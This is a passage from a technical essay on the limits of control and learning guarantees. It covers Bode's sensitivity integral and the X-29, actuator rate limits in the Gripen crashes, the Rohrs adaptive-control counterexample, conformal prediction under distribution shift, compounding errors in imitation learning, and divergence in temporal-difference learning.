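With Ω = 40 the floor is exp(6*π*/40), or about 1.6. A flat |*S*| of 1.6 would be useless because it amplifies every disturbance, including the slow ones the autopilot is meant to remove. Stein therefore assumed a more practical shape, in which |*S*| rises in proportion to frequency up to 3 rad/s and stays at *M* from there to 40. The integral of ln |*S*| is then 40 ln *M* − 3, and setting this equal to 6*π* gives *M* ≈ 1.73, which Stein reports as roughly 1.75.

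The phase margin can be calculated from a triangle, as it was for the LQR. When *L* has size 1 and lies 1/*M* from −1, it must rotate by 2 arcsin(1/(2*M*)) to reach −1, which is about 33 degrees here. A smoothed version of the shape, which a real controller could produce, reached 35 degrees. The military specification required 45 degrees. A loop of this shape could meet that requirement only if *M* were 1.31 or below, which would take an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s, twice what the aircraft had.

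Engineers can do this calculation without designing a controller. But teams at Grumman, Honeywell and elsewhere had begun with synthesis software, which computes a controller from weights that the designer chooses. The software had no term for available bandwidth unless someone added one, and the teams realised only late in the project that the shortfall was unavoidable. Stein recalls "heated arguments among designers" before everyone agreed.

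The X-29 flew under an exemption from the specification, and the margins measured in flight were close to those Stein derived from the integral. These margins were thin, as the floor implied, but they were enough for a research aircraft under close supervision, and the X-29 completed 374 test flights without incident. For later aircraft, Stein suggests as a rule of thumb that the available bandwidth be at least ten times the unstable pole, compared with less than seven times for the X-29.

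### Why bounded actuators give only local stability

Bode's integral describes a linear loop, in which a disturbance twice as large produces a response twice as large. Actuators stop behaving linearly when they reach their limits. Suppose *x* changes at the rate *px* + *u*, with *p* positive, and the command *u* is limited to between −*U* and *U*. Once *x* is larger than *U*/*p*, *px* exceeds the most the actuator can supply, and *x* grows without bound under any controller. An unstable plant with bounded actuators can therefore be stabilized only locally, for starting points within some region around the target.

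A limit on the actuator's speed has a similar effect. If the actuator starts at zero and can change *u* by at most *R* per second, its best response to a positive *x* is to move at full speed in the negative direction. This returns *x* to zero only if *x* starts below *R*/*p*², so doubling the plant's growth rate *p* cuts the recoverable region to a quarter of its size.

These regions limit what a stability proof can claim. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for both fields, explains the usual tool, a Lyapunov function. It assigns each state a positive number, similar to an energy, and a designer proves stability by showing that the number never rises along the system's path. For the LQR, the optimal cost is such a function, so one calculation establishes both optimality and stability. In the linear model, the stability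 guarantee holds from every state. If the plant is unstable and the actuator is limited, the guarantee holds only in a region around the target, and the same is true for a learned policy.

Even before control is lost altogether, speed limits also delay a control surface's response to commands. A surface that can turn at 50 degrees per second can follow a 10-degree swing at frequencies up to 5 rad/s, but a 20-degree swing only up to 2.5 rad/s, so the available bandwidth shrinks as commands get larger. If a sinusoidal command requires twice the actuator's maximum speed, the surface moves in a triangular wave and lags the command by about 38 degrees, which is more than the X-29's phase margin.

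Stein simulated his X-29 controller with a limit on how fast the control surface could move. Small commands gave the expected response, with an overshoot of about 100%. As he increased the commands, the surface reached its top speed, and a very small further increase made the simulated aircraft diverge.

### The Gripen crashes

On 2 February 1989 a prototype of the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, crashed while landing on one of its first test flights. The aircraft was unstable in pitch, and Stein estimates that the instability grew at about half the rate of the X-29's. He gave his lecture before the official conclusions were out and relied on press reports that the control laws had become unstable when the control surfaces reached their speed limits. His notes from 2003 confirm that investigators attributed the crash to unstable oscillations involving saturated actuators.

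After Saab redesigned the control laws, a second Gripen flown by the same pilot crashed in August 1993 during an air display over central Stockholm. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board, Statens haverikommission (SHK), attributes both crashes to flaws in the control system. Its account of the second crash shows how a limit on actuator speed can stop a controller from stabilising an aircraft.

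The pilot was coming out of a slow left turn at about 270 metres when he briefly pushed the stick fully to the right, and the aircraft rolled further than he intended. His corrections drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed, so the aircraft responded with a growing delay. He was reacting to movements that no longer matched his commands, and each correction made the swing larger, which engineers call pilot-induced oscillation. The automatic stabiliser needed the same surfaces and at one point pushed them the same way as the pilot, which pitched the nose up sharply. About two and a half seconds after he began to leave the turn, the aircraft was uncontrollable, and he ejected safely.

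A warning light was meant to come on when the control surfaces had been moving at top speed for too long, but it came on after control was lost. Engineers had delayed all such warnings by about a second to avoid false alarms, without analysing how the delay would affect each one.

The weakness had appeared in simulator tests before the crash. An engineer testing the control software made the aircraft pitch up out of control with a few full movements of the stick. A test pilot could reproduce this, though less easily, and reviewers closed the report with "No action" because they judged that pilots don't normally fly like that. SHK found this judgement reasonable, but said that the known link between limits on control-surface speed and pilot-induced oscillation should have prompted a deeper analysis. In Saab's simulations, pilots struggled to keep control once the surfaces spent more than about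 2% of the time at top speed.

The assumption about normal flying rested partly on simulators, in which pilots behaved differently. SHK compared real and simulated landings by three test pilots in similar turbulence. On Saab's measure of stick activity, the pilots scored 14, 24 and 11 in the air but 10, 7 and 2 in the simulator. The crashed aircraft also differed from those for which Saab had approved the software. It was more than 10% lighter than the test aircraft, and its stick moved further sideways and needed less force.

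SHK contrasts this with French practice on the Rafale fighter, whose software restricts the pilot's commands so that they can't drive the aircraft to its limits. The French accept the resulting loss of performance. Saab redesigned the Gripen's control laws again, this time successfully. Stein had warned in 1989 that a redesign can allow for slower control surfaces only by assuming less available bandwidth, which by Bode's integral means worse sensitivity.

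### Adaptive control and its stability proofs

One remedy for a model that leaves something out is adaptive control, which changes the controller's gains in response to its errors while it runs. Vernade and colleagues trace its rise to the 1960s, when engineers wanted autopilots and industrial regulators that could cope with changing plants. At the end of the 1970s, theorists proved that several such schemes were stable from any starting point and for any size of error in the plant's parameters.

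A small example shows how these proofs work. The output *y* of a plant changes at the rate −*y* + 2*u*, but the designer doesn't know those numbers. The designer wants *y* to follow a reference model whose output *y*ₘ changes at the rate −3*y*ₘ + 3*r*, where *r* is the external command. The controller is

*u* = *k*ᵣ*r* + *k*ᵧ*y*

and the ideal gains, unknown to the designer, are *k*ᵣ = 1.5 and *k*ᵧ = −1. With *e* = *y* − *y*ₘ as the error, the controller changes *k*ᵣ at the rate −*er* and *k*ᵧ at the rate −*ey*. If the output is too high while the command is positive, for example, *k*ᵣ goes down.

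The sum of *e*²/2 and the squares of the two gains' distances from their ideal values is a Lyapunov function. When it is differentiated, the terms that involve the unknown gains cancel, leaving a rate of change of −3*e*². The sum therefore never grows, so the gains stay bounded and the error dies away, even if the designer doesn't know the plant's parameters.

The designer did need to know the plant's form. The proofs assume a known relative degree, which is the number of poles minus the number of zeros and determines how sluggishly the output responds to fast commands. They also assume an upper limit on the number of poles and no unmeasured disturbances. In the example, the terms cancel because the error responds directly to a wrong gain. If a motor adds a lag, the terms no longer cancel.

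### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, studied what happens when these assumptions don't hold. In 1982, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues reported in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that a wide class of adaptive schemes could become unstable. The journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), gives the example that made the result famous. Stein co-authored both papers.

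The plant is the one above with an extra factor:

*y* = 2/(*s* + 1) · 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229) · *u*

Here *s* is the variable of the Laplace transform, which turns differentiation into multiplication by *s*. The extra factor adds two poles at −15 ± 2*i*, whose responses decay fifteen times as fast as that of the pole in the model. For slow signals the factor is close to 1, so a designer would usually ignore it.

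The difference would hardly affect a controller with fixed gains. The loop is stable for every *k*ᵧ between about −17 and 0.5, so at the ideal value of −1 the loop gain could grow about seventeenfold before the loop became unstable. Rohrs and colleagues started the adaptive controller with *k*ᵧ = −0.65, well inside this range, and *k*ᵣ = 1.14, and varied the command and the output disturbance.

| Command *r* | Disturbance | Result |
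|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8*t* | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | Output seems to settle, gains drift, then unstable |
| 0 | Constant 3 | Output seems to settle, gains drift, then unstable |

At 16.1 rad/s, the whole plant delays a sine wave by half a cycle. The pole in the model accounts for just under a quarter of a cycle, and the neglected fast poles add the rest. The output falls when the command should make it rise, so the adaptation rule pushes the gains the wrong way and increases the error it is meant to remove. In the first simulation, the loop became violently unstable while its gains were still well within the range that would be stable if they were fixed.

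A disturbance does not need a special frequency to make *k*ᵧ drift. In the last simulation, the command is zero, so the reference output is zero and the error equals the measured output. The rule then changes *k*ᵧ at a rate equal to minus the square of the measured output, so *k*ᵧ can only decrease. Feedback reduces the constant disturbance of 3 to about 3/(1 − 2*k*ᵧ), which slows the drift but never stops it. If we assume the plant settles instantly, we can estimate that *k*ᵧ reaches −17 after roughly 800 seconds.

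By the same estimate, a disturbance a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as long to make the loop fail. Rohrs and colleagues found the same inverse-square relation and stressed that filtering the disturbance only postpones the failure. A brief test is even more misleading here than with the slowly growing instability in Doyle's LQG example, because the output looks better and better until the loop fails.

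They traced both failures to the adaptation rule's infinite gain, meaning that no fixed number limits the ratio of its output to its input. The small-gain theorem, which guarantees stability when the total gain around a loop is below 1, therefore doesn't apply. Their explanation of how infinite gain leads to instability was partly heuristic, supported by simulations. They acknowledged that engineers were running adaptive systems in practice and that nobody had established how those systems differed from the published algorithms. They advised using the published algorithms only with a safeguard, such as a backup controller known to be stable.

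### The repairs and what each one assumes

In a commentary printed with Rohrs and colleagues' paper, Karl Johan Åström, one of the inventors of the self-tuning regulator, attributed much of the trouble to poor data. With a constant command, every pair of gains on the line *k*ᵣ = 0.5 − *k*ᵧ gives the right steady output in the example, including (1.5, −1) and (17.5, −17). All these pairs fit the data equally well, so a small disturbance can push the gains along the line. A sinusoidal command narrows the line to a single point. This is why the command must be persistently exciting, meaning that it keeps varying enough to identify the gains.

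But the varying command that made the loop unstable in the first simulation met the usual definition of sufficient excitation. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the excitation must be mainly at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and strong enough to outweigh the disturbances. A controller holding a chemical reactor at one temperature can't count on such a command. Åström suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is too weak, either adding a perturbation or switching off the adaptation.

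Other repairs change the adaptation rule. A dead zone, for example, stops adaptation whenever the error is below a threshold. In the simulation with a constant disturbance of 3, a threshold of 0.5 would halt the drift at *k*ᵧ = −2.5 but leave an error of 0.5. With a disturbance of 20, the same threshold would let *k*ᵧ drift past −17. The designer must therefore know how large the disturbance can be, and unmodelled dynamics make this harder because their contribution to the error grows with the signals in the loop.

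Leakage constantly pulls the gains towards zero or another chosen value. If it pulls *k*ᵧ towards zero at a rate of 0.1 times its size, the drift in this example also ends at −2.5. Leakage needs no threshold, but a disturbance of 50 would still push the balance point beyond −17. It also pulls when the gains are already right, so it relies on the chosen value being a reasonable guess. Zero is a bad guess for an unstable plant, because the loop can become unstable as the gains decay and then has to relearn them.

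Projection keeps the gains inside fixed limits. The designer must know limits that contain suitable gains and exclude dangerous ones. In this example the first-order model can't supply the lower limit, because it predicts stability for every negative *k*ᵧ. The limit of −17 comes from the fast poles that the designer left out. Safe limits don't guarantee stability either, since the first simulation went unstable with gains that would have been safe if they had been constant.

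Researchers took decades to turn such repairs into usable margins. A timeline of the field by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists various robustness modifications after Rohrs' example and guaranteed margins as a separate milestone. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, likewise describes practically meaningful margins as a long-standing open problem. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues offer a solution based on a smoothed form of projection, which removes an earlier restriction on the plant's starting state. Both solutions require a linear, time-invariant plant whose states are all measurable. Doyle's example showed how important measurable states are for the LQR.

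Vernade and colleagues combine reinforcement learning with adaptive control. A learned policy plans the movements of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, and an adaptive controller makes each joint follow the plan. They report that the combination runs well and keeps adapting when the joints' dynamics change. The controller treats each joint as a separate linear system with two poles and puts everything else into a disturbance term *η*. The researchers note that this model is useful if *η* is small. Fast running makes it harder to keep *η* small, because each joint then pushes harder on its neighbours. On a physical robot, the motors would also add lags that the two-pole model omits, just as the first-order model omitted the fast poles in Rohrs' plant.

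## Learning guarantees when the data differ from those assumed

An adaptive controller depends on the signals it receives while it learns. In Rohrs' example, a constant command carried too little information to determine the gains, and they drifted until the loop failed. Guarantees in machine learning also depend on data. Many assume nothing about the form of the system, only that the data used to fit or calibrate a method come from the same source as the data it is later used on. When that assumption fails, accuracy can drop by a few percentage points, or an estimate can grow without limit.

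### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a predictor's past errors into intervals that contain the right answer with a stated probability, called the coverage. It works with any predictor, though a bad one gets wide intervals. Suppose a bus company's app predicts journey times, and the company wants an interval that contains the true time on at least 90% of journeys. In split conformal prediction, the simplest version, the company takes these steps:

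1. Fit the predictor on one set of journeys and leave it fixed.
2. Run it on *n* further journeys, the calibration set, and record a score for each. Here the score is the size of the error in minutes.
3. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, where *k* is (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, and *α* is the allowed miss rate.
4. For each new journey, report the prediction plus or minus the threshold.

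With 99 calibration journeys and a miss rate of 10%, *k* is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 4 minutes, the app shows its prediction plus or minus 4 minutes.

The proof assumes that the 99 old journeys and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although each card changes the odds for the next. Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that exchangeability makes the new error equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100 (the largest). The new error is within the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. The argument uses no facts about buses, traffic or the predictor.

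The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, so with one particular set of 99 journeys the long-run coverage could easily be 87% or 93%. It is also an average over kinds of journey. Suppose 10% of journeys take place in rain, and the error exceeds 4 minutes on 5% of dry journeys and 55% of wet ones. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, as the theorem requires, but coverage on wet journeys is only 45%.

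### How coverage falls when the data shift

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. One such event is that the new error falls within the threshold. If the distributions of new and old journeys are 0.05 apart, and the new journeys are independent of the calibration set, the probability of that event can fall by at most 0.05, so guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to 85%. Actual coverage can be nearly that low. If 5% of new journeys run into a newly closed road and have larger errors than any in the calibration set, coverage is 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%.

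The assured coverage falls in proportion to the distance, but ordinary changes can produce large distances. If a wet season raises the share of rainy journeys from 10% to 50%, the distance is 0.4 and only 50% coverage is assured. Actual coverage is 70% if the miss rates in each kind of weather are the same as before. If roadworks instead double the size of every error, and the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, coverage drops from 90% to about 59%. Halving every error would raise it to 99.9%.

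Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, point out that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether a mild shift will produce too little coverage or too much. In their example, which uses a data set of Australian electricity use from 1999, the coverage of conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target over a substantial stretch of time.

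Their main theorem covers data that drift continually or depend on one another, as well as a single change between calibration and use. For each old data point, it uses the distance between the distribution of the whole data sequence and the distribution of that sequence with the old point and the new one swapped. The loss of coverage is at most the average of these distances, with a small correction for the new point. For independent data, a swap puts two points out of place, so each distance can be nearly twice the distance between the two points' own distributions. When that distance is 0.05, the theorem guarantees only about 80% coverage. The simpler argument guarantees 85% because it uses the fact that all the old journeys come from one distribution.

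The sharper form of the theorem depends only on the distances between scores. If the company repaints its buses, new data would be easy to distinguish from old in camera images, but coverage would not fall as long as the errors in journey time stay the same.

### Repairs for lost coverage

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) deals with the case in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For the bus company, this means more rain but the same pattern of errors in any given weather. The paper's method restores the 90% guarantee by weighting each old score by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its input in the new data divided by its probability in the old. A wet journey gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a dry one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The threshold is the score at which the running total of the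 weights reaches 90% of the full total. The full total includes the weight of the new journey, whose error the method treats as infinite.

*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that weighting the scores reduces the effective sample size, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. With 90 dry and 9 wet journeys, the 99 weighted scores are worth about 36 unweighted ones by a common rule of thumb. If only 1% of the old journeys had been wet, a new journey on a rainy day would carry a third of the total weight itself. The interval would then be infinite, because the known scores would carry only two thirds of the weight and could not reach the required 90%.

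The method needs an accurate likelihood ratio. The company can estimate this ratio by counting if the only input is something simple like rain, but for camera images it would have to compare probabilities over thousands of pixels. The guarantee also fails if the wet season brings roadworks, because errors are then larger in the same weather. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that the new distribution also must not depend on the calibration data. If the company studies the 99 errors and then moves its buses to the routes with the smallest ones, the standard weighting loses its guarantee.

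Barber and colleagues use weights that the designer fixes in advance, without knowing a likelihood ratio. When data drift, the designer can give a journey from *k* days ago a weight of *ρ*ᵏ, with *ρ* slightly below 1. Suppose there is one journey a day, the journeys are independent, and each day back adds 0.001 to the distance from today's distribution. With equal weights on the last 99 days, the theorem limits the loss of coverage to 9.9 percentage points, which leaves at least about 80%. With *ρ* = 0.95, the loss is at most 3.7 points, which leaves at least about 86%, but the 99 scores are then equivalent to only about 39 equally weighted ones.

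These weights don't reduce coverage if the data are exchangeable, whereas weights based on a wrong likelihood ratio can. But the designer rarely knows the distances needed to calculate the bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends giving more weight to recent data, which helps if the drift is gradual but not if the city changed its whole road layout last night. Giving every old journey a weight of zero would remove the loss of coverage but make the interval infinite.

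Gibbs and Candès make no assumption about the shift and obtain a weaker guarantee. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, replaces the fixed miss rate *α* in the algorithm with a working value *α*ₜ, which changes after each outcome:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *η*(*α* − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and *η* is a step size. With *α* = 0.1 and their choice of *η* = 0.005, a miss lowers the working value by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits balance one miss.

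If the working value falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the interval becomes empty and must miss. The working value therefore stays between −*η* and 1 + *η*. Every miss beyond the allowed rate pushes it down by a fixed amount, so the number of excess misses is limited too. After *T* predictions, the observed miss rate differs from *α* by at most

(max(*α*₁, 1 − *α*₁) + *η*) / (*Tη*)

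where *α*₁ is the starting value. With *α*₁ = 0.1, this is 181/*T*. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 predictions, or about 50 years of daily forecasts. The actual rate may settle much sooner, but Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound is roughly tight after a bad start.

A long-run average guarantees little about any particular day. An app that shows an infinite interval on nine days out of ten and an empty one on the tenth has exactly 90% coverage but is useless. The adaptive method can also produce infinite intervals, since 23 misses in a row push its working value from 0.1 to below zero. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also describes the guarantee for arbitrary, unknown shifts as coverage on average over the stream of data.

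Coverage guarantees for shorter periods need more assumptions. According to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), the earlier analysis of short-term coverage assumed that the size of the shift was known, that the data followed a hidden Markov model and that the predictor stayed fixed. The 2022 paper removes all three assumptions, but it still assumes that coverage changes smoothly with the working value when it turns its result into a bound on local coverage.

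In 2021, Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method by predicting the volatility of share prices. They examined 12 stocks and presented four on which the non-adaptive method clearly failed. That method kept the working value at 0.1, although it recalculated its threshold every day from the scores of the last 1,250 trading days. One of the four was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, on which it failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90% on all 12 stocks, but they measured it over windows of 500 trading days, so two weeks of poor predictions would barely change the result. The adaptive method also needs the correct answer after each prediction, which a bus company has once the bus arrives but a hospital may never have for a diagnosis.

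### Imitation learning

In imitation learning, the program's own actions can cause the distribution shift. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats learning a policy from an expert's demonstrations as an ordinary problem of predicting the expert's action from the state. Suppose a car learns to keep its lane from recordings of a careful driver. In the states that the driver visits, the car's action is wrong with probability *ε* = 0.001 per step, so if the car stayed in those states it would make one mistake on average over *T* = 1,000 steps. But a mistake can take the car towards the verge, where the driver never went, and the recordings contain no example of how to get back.

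Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let *e*ₜ be the probability of a mistake at step *t* in the states the expert visits. These probabilities average *ε*, so they add up to *εT*. Until its first mistake, the learner follows the expert's path, so the probability that the first mistake happens at step *t* is at most *e*ₜ. If each step costs at most 1, everything from the first mistake onwards costs at most *T*. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

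*T*(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*_T) = *εT*²

For the car, this is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000, the maximum possible over 1,000 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing at these values.

The worst case can occur with a learner that always errs on the first step and never again on the expert's path. Its average error is exactly 0.001, but if it can't recover, it loses all 1,000 steps. If the mistakes are spread evenly instead, a learner that never recovers has erred by step *t* with probability 1 − 0.999ᵗ and makes 368 mistakes on average.

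| Steps, *T* | Expected mistakes on the expert's states, *εT* | Expected mistakes if the learner never recovers | Bound, *εT*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Errors can compound even when the learner sometimes recovers. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In use, it receives its own previous output instead of the correct previous item it received in training. A second mistake can cancel the first, but their formula still gives about 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps.

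### Labels on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues propose collecting the expert's advice in the states the learner reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), starts with behaviour cloning. It then runs the learned policy and records the states the policy reaches, and the expert gives the right action for each. The algorithm adds these answers to the earlier data and trains a new policy on all of it. After many rounds, it keeps the policy that does best in validation.

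The error rate *ε* now refers to the states that the learner itself visits. Suppose the learner drives for some number of steps and the expert then takes over. Delaying the handover by one step changes one action, which is wrong with an average probability of *ε*. If one wrong action adds at most *u* to the total cost when the expert drives from then on, each delay adds at most *uε* on average. Going from the expert driving the whole way to the learner driving the whole way takes *T* delays, so the extra cost is at most *uTε*.

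If the expert can always recover from a wrong action at a cost of 10, then *u* is 10 and the extra cost in the example is at most 10. If a wrong action sends the car off a bridge, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is 1,000 again. The improvement from order *εT*² to order *εT* therefore depends on whether the expert can recover at low cost, which no training algorithm can guarantee.

DAgger also needs an expert who is available throughout training, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*. Some policy of the chosen type must be able to match the expert across all the states collected, or *ε* stays large. Ross and colleagues reported better results than earlier methods on the games Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros. A simulated kart can leave the track as often as training requires, but a real car would need a safety driver to handle an early policy's mistakes.

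### Imitation with continuous actions

Counting mistakes works for discrete actions such as chess moves, but a learner almost never matches an expert's continuous actions, such as steering angles, exactly. Its error rate is then close to 1 however small the differences are, so the bounds above no longer help. Researchers have to measure the size of each error instead. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the learner's error when deployed can then exceed its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

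Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of imitation problems in which every learning algorithm that returns a smooth policy suffers exponential growth in error, even though the conditions seem favourable to the learner. The plant and the expert are both smooth and deterministic. The plant is also exponentially stable, with or without the expert in control, so the effect of any disturbance shrinks at a steady rate. The learner sees only demonstrations and doesn't know the plant's dynamics. Its policy may add random noise only if the noise has the same distribution in every state.

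The proof uses two plants, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The learner has too little data to tell which plant and expert it is facing. A policy that did nothing would be stable on both plants but would not imitate the expert, while one that does imitate the expert destabilises at least one plant.

A simplified plant shows how quickly the error can grow. Suppose a deviation *x* becomes 0.8*x* + *bu* at the next step, where *u* is the command and *b* is either 1 or −1. An expert who knows *b* chooses *u* = −0.4*bx*, which reduces the deviation to 0.4*x*. A learner whose command has the wrong sign increases it to 1.2*x*. A deviation of 0.001 then grows to about 9 in 50 steps, although it would have shrunk toward zero without control.

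Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated several learned policies on a plant built to be hard in this way. The expert kept one coordinate at zero, and they measured how far that coordinate strayed under each policy. Ordinary behaviour cloning, which minimised the squared error in the actions, had large compounding errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better. It improved further with action chunking, in which it executed four or eight actions at a time without observing the state in between. A likely reason is that the plant's own stability can shrink deviations while the policy isn't reacting to them.

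Two baselines that had learned nothing, one sending random commands and the other sending none, eventually did better than all the learned policies. Their errors were larger at first but didn't accumulate. The simulation measures how much accuracy is lost on a plant designed to be difficult, but it doesn't establish how often real robots face such plants.

Learners can avoid the exponential result in several ways. It doesn't apply to policies that are not smooth, that plan several actions ahead, or whose randomness depends strongly on the state. Knowing the plant's dynamics also helps, although the required computation may be impractical. If the expert stabilises the plant and the demonstrations vary widely enough around the expert's usual path, plain behaviour cloning is sufficient. But for some plants that are unstable without control, demonstrations alone are not enough, whatever the algorithm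 or type of policy.

### Temporal-difference learning

A learning method can also fail when its data include all the right states but in the wrong proportions. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the value of each state, which is the total reward expected from there on, discounted by a factor *γ* per step. After each move, the program shifts its estimate for the state it has left towards the reward just received plus *γ* times its current estimate for the next state. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

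When there are too many states to store a separate value for each, the program uses function approximation. It describes each state by a few numbers, called features, and computes the state's value from those features and adjustable weights. Changing a weight to correct one state's value also changes the values of other states.

In *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (1996), Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used a two-state example to show how this can go wrong. The process moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there. Every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. A single feature equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so with weight *w* the estimated values are *w* and 2*w*. Setting *w* to zero makes both estimates exactly right.

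Suppose the program updates only state 1. With *α* now standing for the step size, the update is

*w* ← *w* + *α*(*γ* · 2*w* − *w*) = (1 + *α*(2*γ* − 1))*w*

For *γ* = 0.99 and *α* = 0.1, each update multiplies the weight by 1.098. After 100 updates, the weight is about 11,500 times its starting value. Each update raises the value of state 1 towards the higher value of state 2, but it also raises the value of state 2 by twice as much.

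A smaller step size only slows the growth, as *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) notes for a variant of the example. With *α* = 0.01, growth by the same factor takes about 960 updates.

An update on state 2 lowers the weight, because the process stays in state 2 and the discounted target, *γ* · 2*w*, is slightly smaller in size than 2*w*. The update includes the feature as a factor, so

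*w* ← *w* + *α*(*γ* · 2*w* − 2*w*) · 2 = (1 − 4*α*(1 − *γ*))*w*

Each update on state 2 multiplies the weight by 0.996. If the program alternates between the two states, each pair of updates still multiplies the weight by about 1.094, so the weight diverges. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's original version fits both states at once by least squares. Each round multiplies the weight by 6*γ*/5, so it diverges for any *γ* above 5/6.

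The process visits state 1 once and then state 2 at every later step. If the program updates the states in that proportion, the weight grows by 9.8% once and then shrinks by 0.4% at each later step. It falls below its starting value after 24 updates on state 2 and continues towards zero. Updating state 2 as often as the process visits it restores convergence with the same features and step size.

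The number of updates required on state 2 for each update on state 1 rises steeply with the discount factor, from 2 at *γ* = 0.9 to 24 at *γ* = 0.99 and 238 at *γ* = 0.999. *TD Convergence* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for a version of the example in which the process can end. There are always some proportions of updates that make the method converge, but the share they allow for the problematic state shrinks as *γ* rises.

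### Why the sampling proportions matter

In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that temporal-difference learning with linear function approximation converges when the program updates its estimates along a single endless run of the process. The process must keep returning to every state, no feature may be a linear combination of the others, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. The policy must also stay fixed, so the theorem doesn't cover a program that changes its behaviour as its estimates change.

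The proof measures total error by weighting each state's squared error by how often the process visits that state. Under this weighting, averaging the estimates over the possible next states can't increase the error, discounting reduces it, and fitting the result with the available features doesn't increase it. The estimates therefore get closer to a fixed answer, which may be poor if the features can't represent the true values.

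If the program samples states in different proportions from those in which the process visits them, averaging over the next states can increase the error. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that for any such proportions, there is an example in which the method diverges. In the journal version, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning* (1997), they thank Richard Sutton for pointing out that their earlier example is no longer a counterexample if the program samples states as the process visits them.

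*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) shows with another two-state example that learning can diverge even with a perfect model of the process. The features are again 1 and 2, and the process is equally likely to go to either state at every step. With *γ* = 0.99, the average update increases the weight if more than about 68% of the sampled states are state 1. The process spends only half its time in state 1, but if a program samples states in the proportions seen in ten random visits, there is a 17% chance that at least seven of those visits were to state 1. With thousands of visits, the risk of exceeding 68% is negligible.

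Programs often learn about one policy from data that another policy produced, which is called off-policy learning. Sutton and Andrew Barto named the combination of off-policy learning, bootstrapping and function approximation the "deadly triad" because it can make value estimates diverge. Yet the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play many Atari video games, combines all three. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 games, three times each, to examine how it avoids divergence.

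The rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. The estimates did not grow without limit in any run. But in 61% of the runs with basic Q-learning, which bootstraps from the network it is training, they exceeded 100 at some point, and they often passed a million before falling back to plausible levels. Variants that bootstrapped from an older copy of the network were the most stable, although in the linear two-state example such a copy only delays divergence. Larger networks were less stable, though van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite.

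These experiments are also old, and their failure rates apply to the networks and games of the time. But they show that learning can succeed outside the conditions of the convergence theorem. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced the pattern in the original two-state example by adding one adjustable number *u*, so that the estimated values became *w*(1 + *u*) and *w*(2 + *u*). When they sampled both states equally often, the estimates first grew as if diverging, then settled at the correct value of zero.

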